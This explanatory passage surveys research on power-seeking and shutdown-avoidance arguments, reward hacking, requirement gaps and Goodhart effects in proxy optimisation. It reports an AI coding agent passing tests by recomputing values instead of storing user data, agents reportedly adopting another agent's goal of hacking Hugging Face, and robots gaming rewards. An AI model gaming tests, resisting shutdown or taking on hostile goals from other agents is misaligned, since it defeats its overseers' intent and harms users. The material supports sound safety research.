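The result is stronger if the extra power lets the agent make any outcome more likely. Suppose one van goes to one of the three towns at random, with equal chances. A second van lets the agent raise the chance of any one town to a half, with the rest split evenly between the other two. Every agent with any preference among the towns takes the second van, because it can make its favourite more likely. Such an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get that van.

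The argument about shutdown works the same way. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it could get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options, so a random agent is more likely to choose survival. Free information also adds to an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it.

Real options rarely line up so neatly, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict a random agent's choices. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, giving it a 25% chance. The expected utilities depend on what the agent is like:

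| Agent's utilities | Rule one outcome out | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other nine | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To predict which position an agent will choose, we need to know something about its utilities, but the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

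The prediction that a maximiser will seek power is strongest when the system has a good chance of getting almost complete control. No maximiser would prefer another position to one where it could bring about any outcome it liked with certainty, and nearly complete control is nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

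One agent's power in this sense also needn't reduce anyone else's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does tend to limit another's, but Tarsney doesn't settle when that happens.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from random desires, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the second bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

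### Are the goals random?

Nobody picks an AI system's goals at random, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real goals resemble random ones. Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The objection is mainly to theorems published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, which show that agents with most reward functions keep their options open. "Most" here means that if you shuffle the rewards among the possible states, at least as many shuffles favour the position with more options as favour the one with fewer.

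Thorstad replies that an agent maximises its own values, whatever shuffled versions of them would favour. Someone who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean this person was close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would create many more shuffles that favour crime without making crime any more likely.

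Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent could only count sheep. With enough of these states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there for good. If agents would do this, there is an easy fix for those that resist shutdown. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Tarsney's argument about survival doesn't depend on the number of states, since it requires only that a live agent can do nothing, but it still assumes random goals.

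Finding power useful is also different from pursuing it by any means. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too. The power-seeking theorems don't show that an AI system would pursue power to the point of taking it from humanity.

These objections don't show that AI systems will be safe. Thorstad is confident partly because he expects capable systems to learn decent values from imperfect training, and that expectation could turn out to be false. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The theorems provide a starting assumption for someone who knows almost nothing about a system's goals.

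A firm with a written utility function can work out when its robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, without relying on a theorem about most utility functions. Suppose the firm gives an undelivered parcel a utility of 0. Halfway over the footbridge, the robot's expected utility is 8 if it stays on and 0 if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid the switch. Once it has delivered the parcel, it has no such reason, provided that its utilities cover only this trip. The firm can also see which number to reconsider.

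### What the firm has to know

All of these calculations fail if the robot maximises something other than its stated utility function. The designer of an explicit maximiser can check this in the code, but the designer of a reward-trained model needs separate evidence. AI systems can also acquire goals that their designers did not give them. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, rather than a human, gave it to them. Nobody could have predicted this from the criteria their developers had written down.

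If the robot maximises its stated function, and the firm knows the robot's probabilities and options, the firm can predict each choice. If the firm doesn't know the options, it can predict only the kind of outcome the robot will try to bring about, and must learn about the means in some other way. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack read transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry it out. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so this source of evidence may not last.

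The firm could also limit the robot to routes that someone has checked. Its choices would then be predictable again and it would stay out of the hospital, but it would miss every good route that nobody had checked.

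## How does the objective come apart from the requirements?

The delivery robot that cut through the hospital maximised its stated utilities. The firm didn't want it in the wards, but nobody had written that down. The *intent* for a system is what the people responsible for it want it to do. They record part of that intent as *requirements*, such as "deliver within half an hour". Someone then turns the requirements into an objective that the system can maximise, and something can be lost at each step.

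### Two gaps that proof can't close

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies these losses in AI agents that write software. The agent writes a program, an evaluator such as a set of tests checks it, and the agent revises the program until it passes. The evaluator checks the program against the requirements, but it also relies on a model of the environment, which is a set of assumptions about the machines, inputs and failures the program will encounter.

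The *requirement gap* is the difference between the intent and the written requirements. The *model gap* is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. A delivery firm has a requirement gap if it forgets to mention hospitals in its written requirements, and a model gap if it tests its robots only in dry weather.

An *evaluation gap* also arises when the evaluator passes a program that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions, usually because the tests don't cover every case. For example, people screened the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified for quality, yet 7.8% of the repairs it counted as correct failed the original developers' own tests. A mathematical proof can close this gap by showing that a program meets its requirements in every case the model allows. But the proof takes the requirements and the model as given, so it can't show that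 either is right.

### The key–value store

A key–value store is a simple kind of database in which a program saves a value under a key, such as a customer's address under the customer's number, and later uses the key to retrieve it. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, built a system in which AI agents write such stores from scratch and try to make them handle as many requests per second as possible.

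In one run, the agents made no progress for about twelve rounds, and then the store's speed jumped about sixfold. The faster store passed every correctness test. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random number generator in the part that looks up values.

The test data came from a standard benchmark that computes each value from its key and a small starting number, called a seed. The agent spotted this pattern, and its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. The tests compared the bytes read with the bytes written, and they always matched.

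This saves a lot of memory. A sample specification from the project has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory budget of 8 GB. A store that keeps the values themselves has to fetch many of them from disk, which is slow. The seeds would take up only 4 GB. But nobody can compute a customer's address from a customer number, so with real data the store would have had nothing to return.

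Krentsel and colleagues find both a requirement gap and a model gap here. The requirement gap was that the requirements didn't state that the store must preserve whatever values its users supply. Few people would think to write that down, and the researchers admit they didn't. The model gap was that the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. A proof would not have caught the problem, because the store always returns the right value when all values come from the generator.

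The model gap seems to have mattered more. If the test values had been unpredictable, the store couldn't have recomputed them and would have failed the existing tests. A written rule that the store must keep its values would have helped less by itself, because the store would still have passed those tests until someone read the code or wrote a new test. Liu and colleagues recommend using hidden random values for each run and adding tests that restart the store or run it low on memory.

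Other failures can occur without a model gap. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser meant to balance work among the "experts", or specialised parts, of an AI model. It improved its score by sending some experts no work.

It is sometimes impossible to tell from the code alone whether a shortcut is a cheat. In another run, Liu and colleagues' agent skipped the usual key lookup because the keys in its test data were closely packed whole numbers, which could serve directly as positions in a list. With most other keys, the store it wrote would silently return wrong results. But if a customer's keys will also be closely packed whole numbers, the designers can add this to the specification, and the same code becomes a legitimate optimisation.

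### Why requirements fall short

Krentsel and colleagues trace the requirement gap to four sources: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change.

Liu and colleagues asked an agent for a store with an "8 GB memory budget" but did not specify any headroom. The agent's first workable store used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting work. Nobody had thought to ask for headroom because any experienced engineer would have left some. Once the specification included it, the same agent left about 15% of the memory free.

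Requirements can be ambiguous. For example, a company's network team and its billing team may read "prioritize VIP traffic" differently. Requirements can also conflict, as when encrypting every request makes it impossible to meet a strict limit on response times and nobody has decided which comes first. They can go out of date when the law, the product or people's priorities change.

A utility function helps most when requirements conflict, since the designer has to decide how much delay the encryption is worth. It doesn't help when the designer omits a requirement, because leaving something out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The robot will then sacrifice any amount of it for the slightest gain in something the function does count.

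Writing requirements more carefully narrows the requirement gap, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that for most systems nobody can ever certify that it has closed. People find it easier to recognise bad behaviour than to state the rule it breaks. They also discover what they want by watching the system work. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out its first refund of over $1,000.

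The objective can fully match the requirements only when the task is small and fixed. Suppose engineers just need a circuit to add two 8-bit numbers correctly, with sums starting again from 0 after 255. There are 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so they can state the requirement exactly and check every case. If they also care about the circuit's speed or temperature, they need new requirements, which may also have gaps.

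Human programmers fill many gaps with common sense, so an expert would probably reject a data store that never stores its users' data. An AI agent may not apply that common sense, and it can try far more versions against the same tests. If one version scores well by exploiting a gap, the agent is likely to find and keep it. Scoring well on the objective through behaviour that defeats the intent is called *reward hacking*, and it doesn't require any wish to deceive.

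### Turning requirements into a score

Even perfect requirements can lose some of their meaning when a designer turns them into a quantity to maximise. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) set requirements for a simulated delivery vehicle with a limited battery. It must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 timesteps in zones that could damage its goods, and keep its risk of collision within a limit. These requirements are thresholds, so a vehicle that reaches its goal 65% of the time meets the first one and need not do better.

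The usual kind of objective is a weighted sum, which has no notion of enough. Suppose we give the vehicle 100 points for arriving and take off a penalty for each timestep in an unsafe zone. It has three possible routes, with invented figures and the same small risk of collision:

| Route | Chance of arriving | Unsafe timesteps | Score, penalty 0.5 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
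| Direct | 90% | 40 | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Partial detour | 65% | 18 | 56 | 47 | 29 |
| Wide detour | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only the partial detour meets the requirements. The direct route spends too long in unsafe zones, and the battery runs out half the time on the wide detour. But no choice of weights makes the vehicle take the partial detour, because the direct route scores highest if the penalty is below 1, the wide detour scores highest if it is above 1, and those two tie for highest at exactly 1.

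With a low penalty, the direct route's extra arrivals outweigh its extra time in danger. With a high penalty, the vehicle gives up necessary arrivals to cut its unsafe time from 18 timesteps to none, because the reduction still earns points even though 18 was already acceptable.

Imrie and colleagues note that engineers can treat violations as a separate constraint instead of a penalty. A common method maximises the reward while keeping the *expected* total of violations within a limit. But if the limit is an average of 20 unsafe timesteps, the vehicle can toss a coin before each trip to choose between the direct route and the wide detour. It then averages exactly 20 unsafe timesteps and arrives 70% of the time, more often than with the partial detour, but breaks the real limit on half its trips.

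An expected utility maximiser can respect a limit on what happens during each trip, because its utility function doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Suppose the function subtracts 1,000 points for any trip with more than 20 unsafe timesteps, and nothing otherwise. The direct route then scores −910, the wide detour 50 and the partial detour 65.

The requirement to arrive with a probability of at least 0.6 is harder to express as a utility function, because it is a limit on a probability. If we take it literally, a 60% chance of arriving and a 100% chance are equally acceptable. Suppose there is a one in five chance that someone cancels the trip. The chances of arriving fall to 48% and 80%, and only the 80% is still acceptable. This violates the independence axiom, because the same chance of cancellation has made two equally good options unequal. So no utility function over outcomes can express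 this requirement exactly. If arriving has any value, a 90% chance counts for more than a 65% chance, though both meet the requirement, and the maximiser may sacrifice something else to get the 90%.

Strict priorities, such as "first avoid collisions, then save time", violate the continuity axiom instead, because no amount of time saved can make up for even a tiny extra risk of collision. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which representing an agent's preferences takes two reward numbers rather than one. The agent compares options on the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Designers may not want a priority this strict, because a vehicle that followed it would take an hour's detour to avoid a one in a billion chance of a collision.

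Designers have often used weighted sums and chosen poor weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested published reward functions for self-driving cars by calculating how often a car could crash before the function rated driving no better than staying parked. Even under the most cautious function, driving scored at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. One argument for such leniency is that a heavy crash penalty can teach a car that is still learning never to move, but the designer could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

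*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes giving each requirement its own test and threshold, and minimising the share of requirements that the system fails. Once a car predicts ordinary steering well enough to pass that test, predicting it even better can't make up for handling rare hazards badly. In the delivery example, the partial detour fails no requirement, so the system chooses it. If no option met every requirement, though, the system would accept one serious failure to avoid two trivial ones, unless the designer had given the serious one more weight. The system also can't count failures of requirements that nobody has written down.

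### Fulfillment Priority Logic

El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, still give the system one number to maximise, but they try to preserve the priorities within it. The designer scores each objective from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success) and combines the scores with a power mean:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

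Here x₁ to xₙ are the n scores, and p controls how strict the combination is. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the worst score counts for more, until in the limit M is simply the worst score. To express "this *and* that", the designer sets p at 0 or below. (At exactly 0, the power mean becomes the geometric mean.)

Suppose we score the delivery vehicle's arrival by its probability, and its unsafe time on a scale from 1 for none to 0 for 50 timesteps. The partial detour scores 0.65 for arrival and 0.64 for unsafe time, and the wide detour scores 0.5 and 1. The wide detour has the higher ordinary average, 0.75 to 0.65. It also scores higher at p = −1, 0.67 to 0.64, but at p = −2 the partial detour scores higher, 0.64 to 0.63. So the method can pick the acceptable route, which no weighted sum could, but only if the designer sets p low enough.

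The method also guarantees a minimum for each objective. If two scores have an ordinary average of 0.5, one of them could be 0. If their power mean at p = −2 is 0.5, neither can be below 0.38. (The paper gives 0.38 as the guarantee for a power mean of 0.9, but its own formula gives 0.83 there.)

Designers can also make an objective less urgent by raising its score artificially. In a simulated moon landing, El Mabsout and colleagues raised the score for saving fuel so that it never fell below a third. The lander therefore first learned to get near the pad, then learned to save fuel once it could land reasonably well.

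Their lander reached the target score after 20,000 training steps, compared with 36,000 for the best rival method. They also trained simulated one-legged robots, whose usual reward gives points for both staying upright and moving forward. Without the new logic, many of the robots earned about 1,000 points by standing still. Under the new logic, standing still scored almost zero because the robot had to move every limb forward. After 48,000 steps, the robots trained with the logic averaged 2,289 points on the usual reward, compared with 750 for those trained without it.

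This suggests that joining requirements with "and" can prevent one kind of reward hacking, at least in simple simulations. But the new objective also gave no points for staying upright, which may explain part of the difference. The method's advantage was learning quickly, and its performance after long training was lower. It also turns thresholds into strong preferences, so a designer who needs an unbreakable limit still has to impose it separately, and no way of combining objectives can supply one that the designer forgot.

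### Kinds of proxy

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy can differ from true utility. A *subset proxy* leaves out some of the things that matter. For example, a university department that judges its research by how many papers it publishes ignores how original they are, and the delivery robot's utilities left out the hospital's patients.

Other proxies include everything that matters but combine it wrongly. Neth's example is someone who cares about two things to different degrees but doesn't know the right weights, so gives them equal weight. The robot that scored a wreck at −20 instead of −40 had a proxy like this. So did the vehicle with the weighted sum, which counted both arrivals and unsafe time but traded one off against the other, when the requirements were thresholds to meet.

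A *correlated proxy* measures something other than what people want, but the two usually go together, as dirt in the cleaner's bag does with a clean floor. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes misspecified rewards in general as correlated with the true objective over some range of policies but not robustly aligned with it. Its example is an exam, which students who know the subject tend to pass.

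These differences call for different repairs. The designer of a subset proxy has to find out what it leaves out, and the missing things may be hard to measure. If only the weights are wrong, asking people about more trade-offs may be enough. A correlated proxy needs regular checks, since the correlation may disappear once a system optimises for the proxy, as Neth warns. The theorems about optimising for a proxy mostly concern subset proxies, but Neth shows that a central theorem also covers correlated proxies, because these leave out the thing people care about.

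Many AI developers now derive the reward from human judgments instead of writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers or actions, and the developers fit a *reward model* to their choices, which scores each option. The usual method assumes that the chance of someone preferring the first option is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the first score minus the second. That chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if the first is one point higher. Training then pushes the AI system towards options with high scores.

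Learning a reward function from comparisons between outcomes can get closer to the correct reward than writing the function directly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write reward functions for setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to diabetes patients and driving on a highway. Even when the model was given an extremely detailed description of the correct reward, the function it wrote was often no closer to that reward than one written without a description. The researchers then had language models choose a few features, such as the share of people in a critical condition and the severity of the lockdown, and learned the weights from comparisons between imagined outcomes. The learned rewards were much closer to the correct ones. However, the comparisons came from a known reward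 function or a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real people's judgments.

A learned reward can fail in all the ways Neth describes. If the chosen features leave out children's schooling, the reward is a subset proxy, and no number of comparisons will give schooling any weight. The weights may also be wrong if the comparisons are too few or inconsistent. And the comparisons measure approval, which is only correlated with quality. People may approve of an answer because it flatters them or hides a mistake, and Neth suggests that chatbots become sycophantic and deceptive because users like it.

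Even honest and careful judgments can leave the reward uncertain. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a substitute for human judgment can match every judgment people have made and still differ from people's judgments on new cases. Suppose the quicker parcel was also the less damaged one in every pair of deliveries the raters compared. A reward for speed and a reward for careful handling would then fit the raters' choices equally well, and the developers couldn't tell from those choices which reward they had.

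## When does maximising a proxy make things worse?

Suppose a firm uses robots to deliver parcels. Its customers want their parcels quickly and undamaged, but the developers reward the robots only for speed. The robots may still improve at both, since a robot that learns to steer well is faster and also drops fewer parcels. Or they may start throwing parcels over fences, which saves time but can damage the contents. Several mathematical models help show when optimising a proxy like this does harm.

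### What happens to the things the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that people care about. Each feature is a number with a minimum value, and true utility rises whenever any feature rises. Raising features uses resources such as time, money and attention, and the system can only reach states whose total resource use stays within a limit. The designer gives the system a proxy that counts some features and omits at least one. The system then changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible.

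Their example is a website that recommends posts and has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, post variety and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, but resources are limited, so their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, variety and well-being start at 6, and nothing can fall below 0. True utility, the sum of the four, is then 16. Their squares add up to 80, below the limit of 100, so the system can raise revenue and engagement to 3.7 each without lowering variety or well-being. This brings true utility to 19.5. Beyond that point, the system has to cut variety and well-being, but true utility keeps rising until all four features reach 5, where it peaks at 20. Because the proxy counts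 only revenue and engagement, the system continues until those two reach 7.07 and the others reach 0. True utility ends at 14.1, lower than at the start.

The last cuts to variety and well-being are the most wasteful. As each falls from 1 to 0, revenue and engagement each rise only from 7.00 to 7.07, so people lose 2 points of value and gain 0.14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that once the proxy reaches its maximum, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If one of them, such as variety, were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the limited resources without changing the proxy, because the proxy doesn't include variety. Those resources could then be used to raise revenue a little, which would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

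The proof holds regardless of how the system searches or how much people care about the omitted feature, but it assumes that cutting a feature always frees some resources. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objected that this assumption rules out cases where two good things reinforce each other. For instance, if miserable users leave the website, driving their well-being to zero would also cut revenue. A system that maximises revenue would then keep them just happy enough to stay.

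### Worse than the best, or worse than before?

A state with every omitted feature at its minimum sounds bad, but it may still be better than the state people started in. Neth shows this with just two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the cost limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best reachable state has both features at 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the system maximises happiness alone, starting with both features at 3 and cutting beauty only when it has to:

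| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

People end up 1.75 worse off than if the system had done nothing. But if both features had started at 2, true utility would have started at 4, and the same final state would have been a gain of 0.25.

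From either start, maximising the proxy yields about 2.4 units less utility than the best reachable state. Neth calls this difference the "ideal proxy loss" and uses it to judge whether a proxy is worth having. If learning to measure beauty would reduce utility by less than 2.4 units, people should do that and maximise true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition for serious harm, called *compactness*. It requires that, for any level of utility you name, the states within the resource limit that reach it form a closed region of limited size, ignoring the limits on how low each feature can fall. Moving far enough in any direction therefore either breaks the resource limit or takes utility below that level. They prove that when compactness holds, maximising any incomplete proxy pushes true utility below any level you name, provided that an omitted feature can fall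 far enough. In Neth's example, happiness can never exceed 4.32, however little beauty there is. If beauty could fall to −100, the system would take it there for an extra 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would end near −96.

Neth has two objections, which show that compactness is neither sufficient nor necessary for the harm. First, the theorem describes what would happen if a feature could fall very far, but perhaps it can't. When both features start at 2 and beauty can't go below 0, compactness holds and people still come out ahead. Second, compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we rescale true utility in the example to lie between 0 and 1, without changing how any two states rank, maximising happiness still leads to the same poor state, but compactness no longer holds.

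Neth offers two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every best reachable state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. When it holds, a system that fully maximises the proxy can't reach a best state. Neth defends this condition by comparing the features to people dividing a fixed sum, with the omitted features as the people absent from the bargaining. The best division is unlikely to leave all the absent people with nothing.

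*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition, which holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every reachable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Full maximisation then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, no state without beauty scores above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if both features start at 3 but fails if they start at 2.

Once we know that omitted features go to their minimum, Actual Balance comes close to restating the conclusion, so it may not persuade anyone who doubts that a proxy is dangerous. But it is useful to a designer, who can ask of each feature the objective omits whether any gain could make up for that feature falling as low as the system could push it. The answer is no for hospital patients and probably yes for the colour of the parcel tape. To answer, the designer only has to rank states, not assign numbers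 to them.

These results don't show how soon the harm begins. A university department that maximises its number of papers might do better research for years before it starts publishing the same paper over and over, but in other cases true utility might fall from the first step.

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to apply decision theory faces a dilemma. A *broad* utility function covers everything that matters, but nobody can write it down. A *narrow* one, such as money, is easy to write down, but maximising it eventually does harm if the balance conditions hold. Averaging over uncertain outcomes doesn't help, because the results also hold if we replace each feature with its expected value. Neth thinks the dilemma affects cost–benefit analysis as well as AI.

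The dilemma matters less for a system with few options, such as a delivery robot that can only choose between the road and the footbridge.

### The optimiser's curse

A proxy can also be inaccurate even if it leaves nothing out. Suppose three options are each worth 0, and the errors in our estimates follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate, even though none of the estimates is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006, used this example, which the page *Optimizer's curse* quotes.

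The optimiser's curse gets worse as the number of options grows. With 1,000 worthless options, the highest estimate averages 3.24, because the maximiser picks the option whose value is most overestimated.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, this only makes the maximiser too optimistic, and the option with the highest estimate is usually still the best bet. The curse does more harm when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose routes in a city are worth 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The robot knows the footbridge well and estimates its value at 8, with an error of about 0.2. It estimates the value of an unfamiliar alley at 9, with an error of about 2. A plain maximiser takes the alley because 9 is the higher estimate.

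Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, with less reliable estimates pulled further. The alley's estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2²), or a fifth, so the alley is probably worth only 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.4. The footbridge's estimate gets a weight of 0.96, which makes the footbridge worth 7.96. So the robot should take the footbridge, but it can only work this out if it knows how unreliable its estimates are.

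We can say more if the proxy score U is the true value V plus an error that is independent of it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a formula for the normal case, when the average value and the average error are both 0:

E[V | U = t] = t × Cov(U, V) / Var(U)

The left side is the average true value of options that score t. Cov(U, V) measures how much the score and the value move together, and Var(U) measures how much the score varies. If the value and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance is 1 and the variance is 2, so the average true value is t/2. An option that scores 6 is worth 3 on average, and the other 3 is error. An option that scores 10 is still better on average than one that scores 6.

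### Rare but enormous errors

This result depends on how quickly the tails of a bell curve thin out. With normal distributions, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 than from a value of 0 and an error of 6. Two moderately unusual results together are much more likely than a single extreme one, so a high score usually includes some real value.

Now suppose the scores are nearly always exact, but one delivery plan in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 1,000 points. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we keep only the plans that score above some bar, this is what we get:

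| Bar | Share of kept plans with the bug | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Raising the minimum proxy score helps up to about 3. Above that, good plans become rarer than buggy ones, and by 5 we do no better than picking a plan at random.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rarer only slowly, as with personal wealth. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors have the same effect as the bug. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the options above the bar falls back to the overall average as the bar rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than an exponential curve, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the average value rises without end.

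They call the fall back to the average "catastrophic". Some readers of the earlier essay thought this was too strong for ending up where you started. One of its writers replied that it depends on the options, since a random answer from a chatbot is just useless, but a very powerful system that put the world into a random state would probably kill everyone.

Developers usually penalise a language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour during training, partly to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model answers as before 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average reward rises by about 1,000. The penalty can still be small, because with a heavy enough tail the original model would already give such answers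 occasionally. The researchers tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This doesn't show that the penalty is enough, because they also think that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes useless optimisation from harmful optimisation by the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the options that score highest on the proxy. Pushing the proxy higher achieves nothing more if this correlation falls to zero (the *weak* Goodhart's law), and does harm if it becomes negative (the *strong* law).

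For example, if a goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal rises to a plateau as the proxy is maximised, which is the weak law. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, the goal rises and then falls back to its average, which is the strong law.

The correlation turns negative because power-law errors that are large enough to lift an option over the bar tend to lift it well over. Suppose the bar is a score of 10, where an option's score is its true value plus an error. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and under one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power laws, errors above 10 average 16.7. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors above 9 average 15, so when it clears the bar its score averages 16, which is lower than the 16.7 averaged by the option worth 0.

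With such errors, even a proxy that matches the goal closely in ordinary data may fail under moderate selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive, and that safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits come from an unfavourable case. If the goal and the errors both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy becomes *more* reliable among the highest-scoring options. If the errors' tail is heavier, the harm may still appear only under strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it began only when they selected about one option in four million.

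### When errors depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, because people may misjudge the worst options most. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the errors average zero and have the same variance for options of every quality, so the proxy looks equally reliable for good and bad options. But the errors have heavier tails for worse options. As the minimum proxy score rises, the options that meet it become worse without limit.

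Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more closely and redefine the terms. They call the effect *strong* only if the goal falls to its minimum, and *weak* if it gets stuck below its maximum. They add a *benign* version, in which the correlation falls to zero but the goal still reaches its maximum.

If the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is always benign. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. When the bar m is high, the average goal among the options that clear it is about

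m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.67m if the goal and the error are independent. It falls to 0.61m if c is 0.4, because error then makes up more of each high score. It rises to 0.86m if c is −0.4, because the error usually lowers a good option's score, so the option has to be better to score as highly. In each case, a higher bar gives better options.

In their heavy-tailed example, by contrast, the goal can't go below 0, and low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. As the bar rises, the average goal falls towards 0, which is the strong effect in their sense. It also falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, the reverse of the usual pattern. With a bar of 10, for example, the average is about 0.01 for one tail and 0.001 for a lighter one. So a designer can't conclude that a proxy is safe just because its errors have fairly light tails.

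Even normally distributed errors can make selection by score less effective if their size depends on the option's value. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives an example in which values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have no error. Nearly every very high score then belongs to a mediocre option with a lucky error, since outstanding options are much rarer. As the bar rises, the average value of the options that clear it levels off at 1. (The comment gives 0, but the mediocre options most likely to clear a high bar are those worth nearly 1.) If every option had the larger error, that average would rise without limit, so measuring the best options more accurately makes the search worse here.

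### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* and distinguishes four mechanisms behind the effect.

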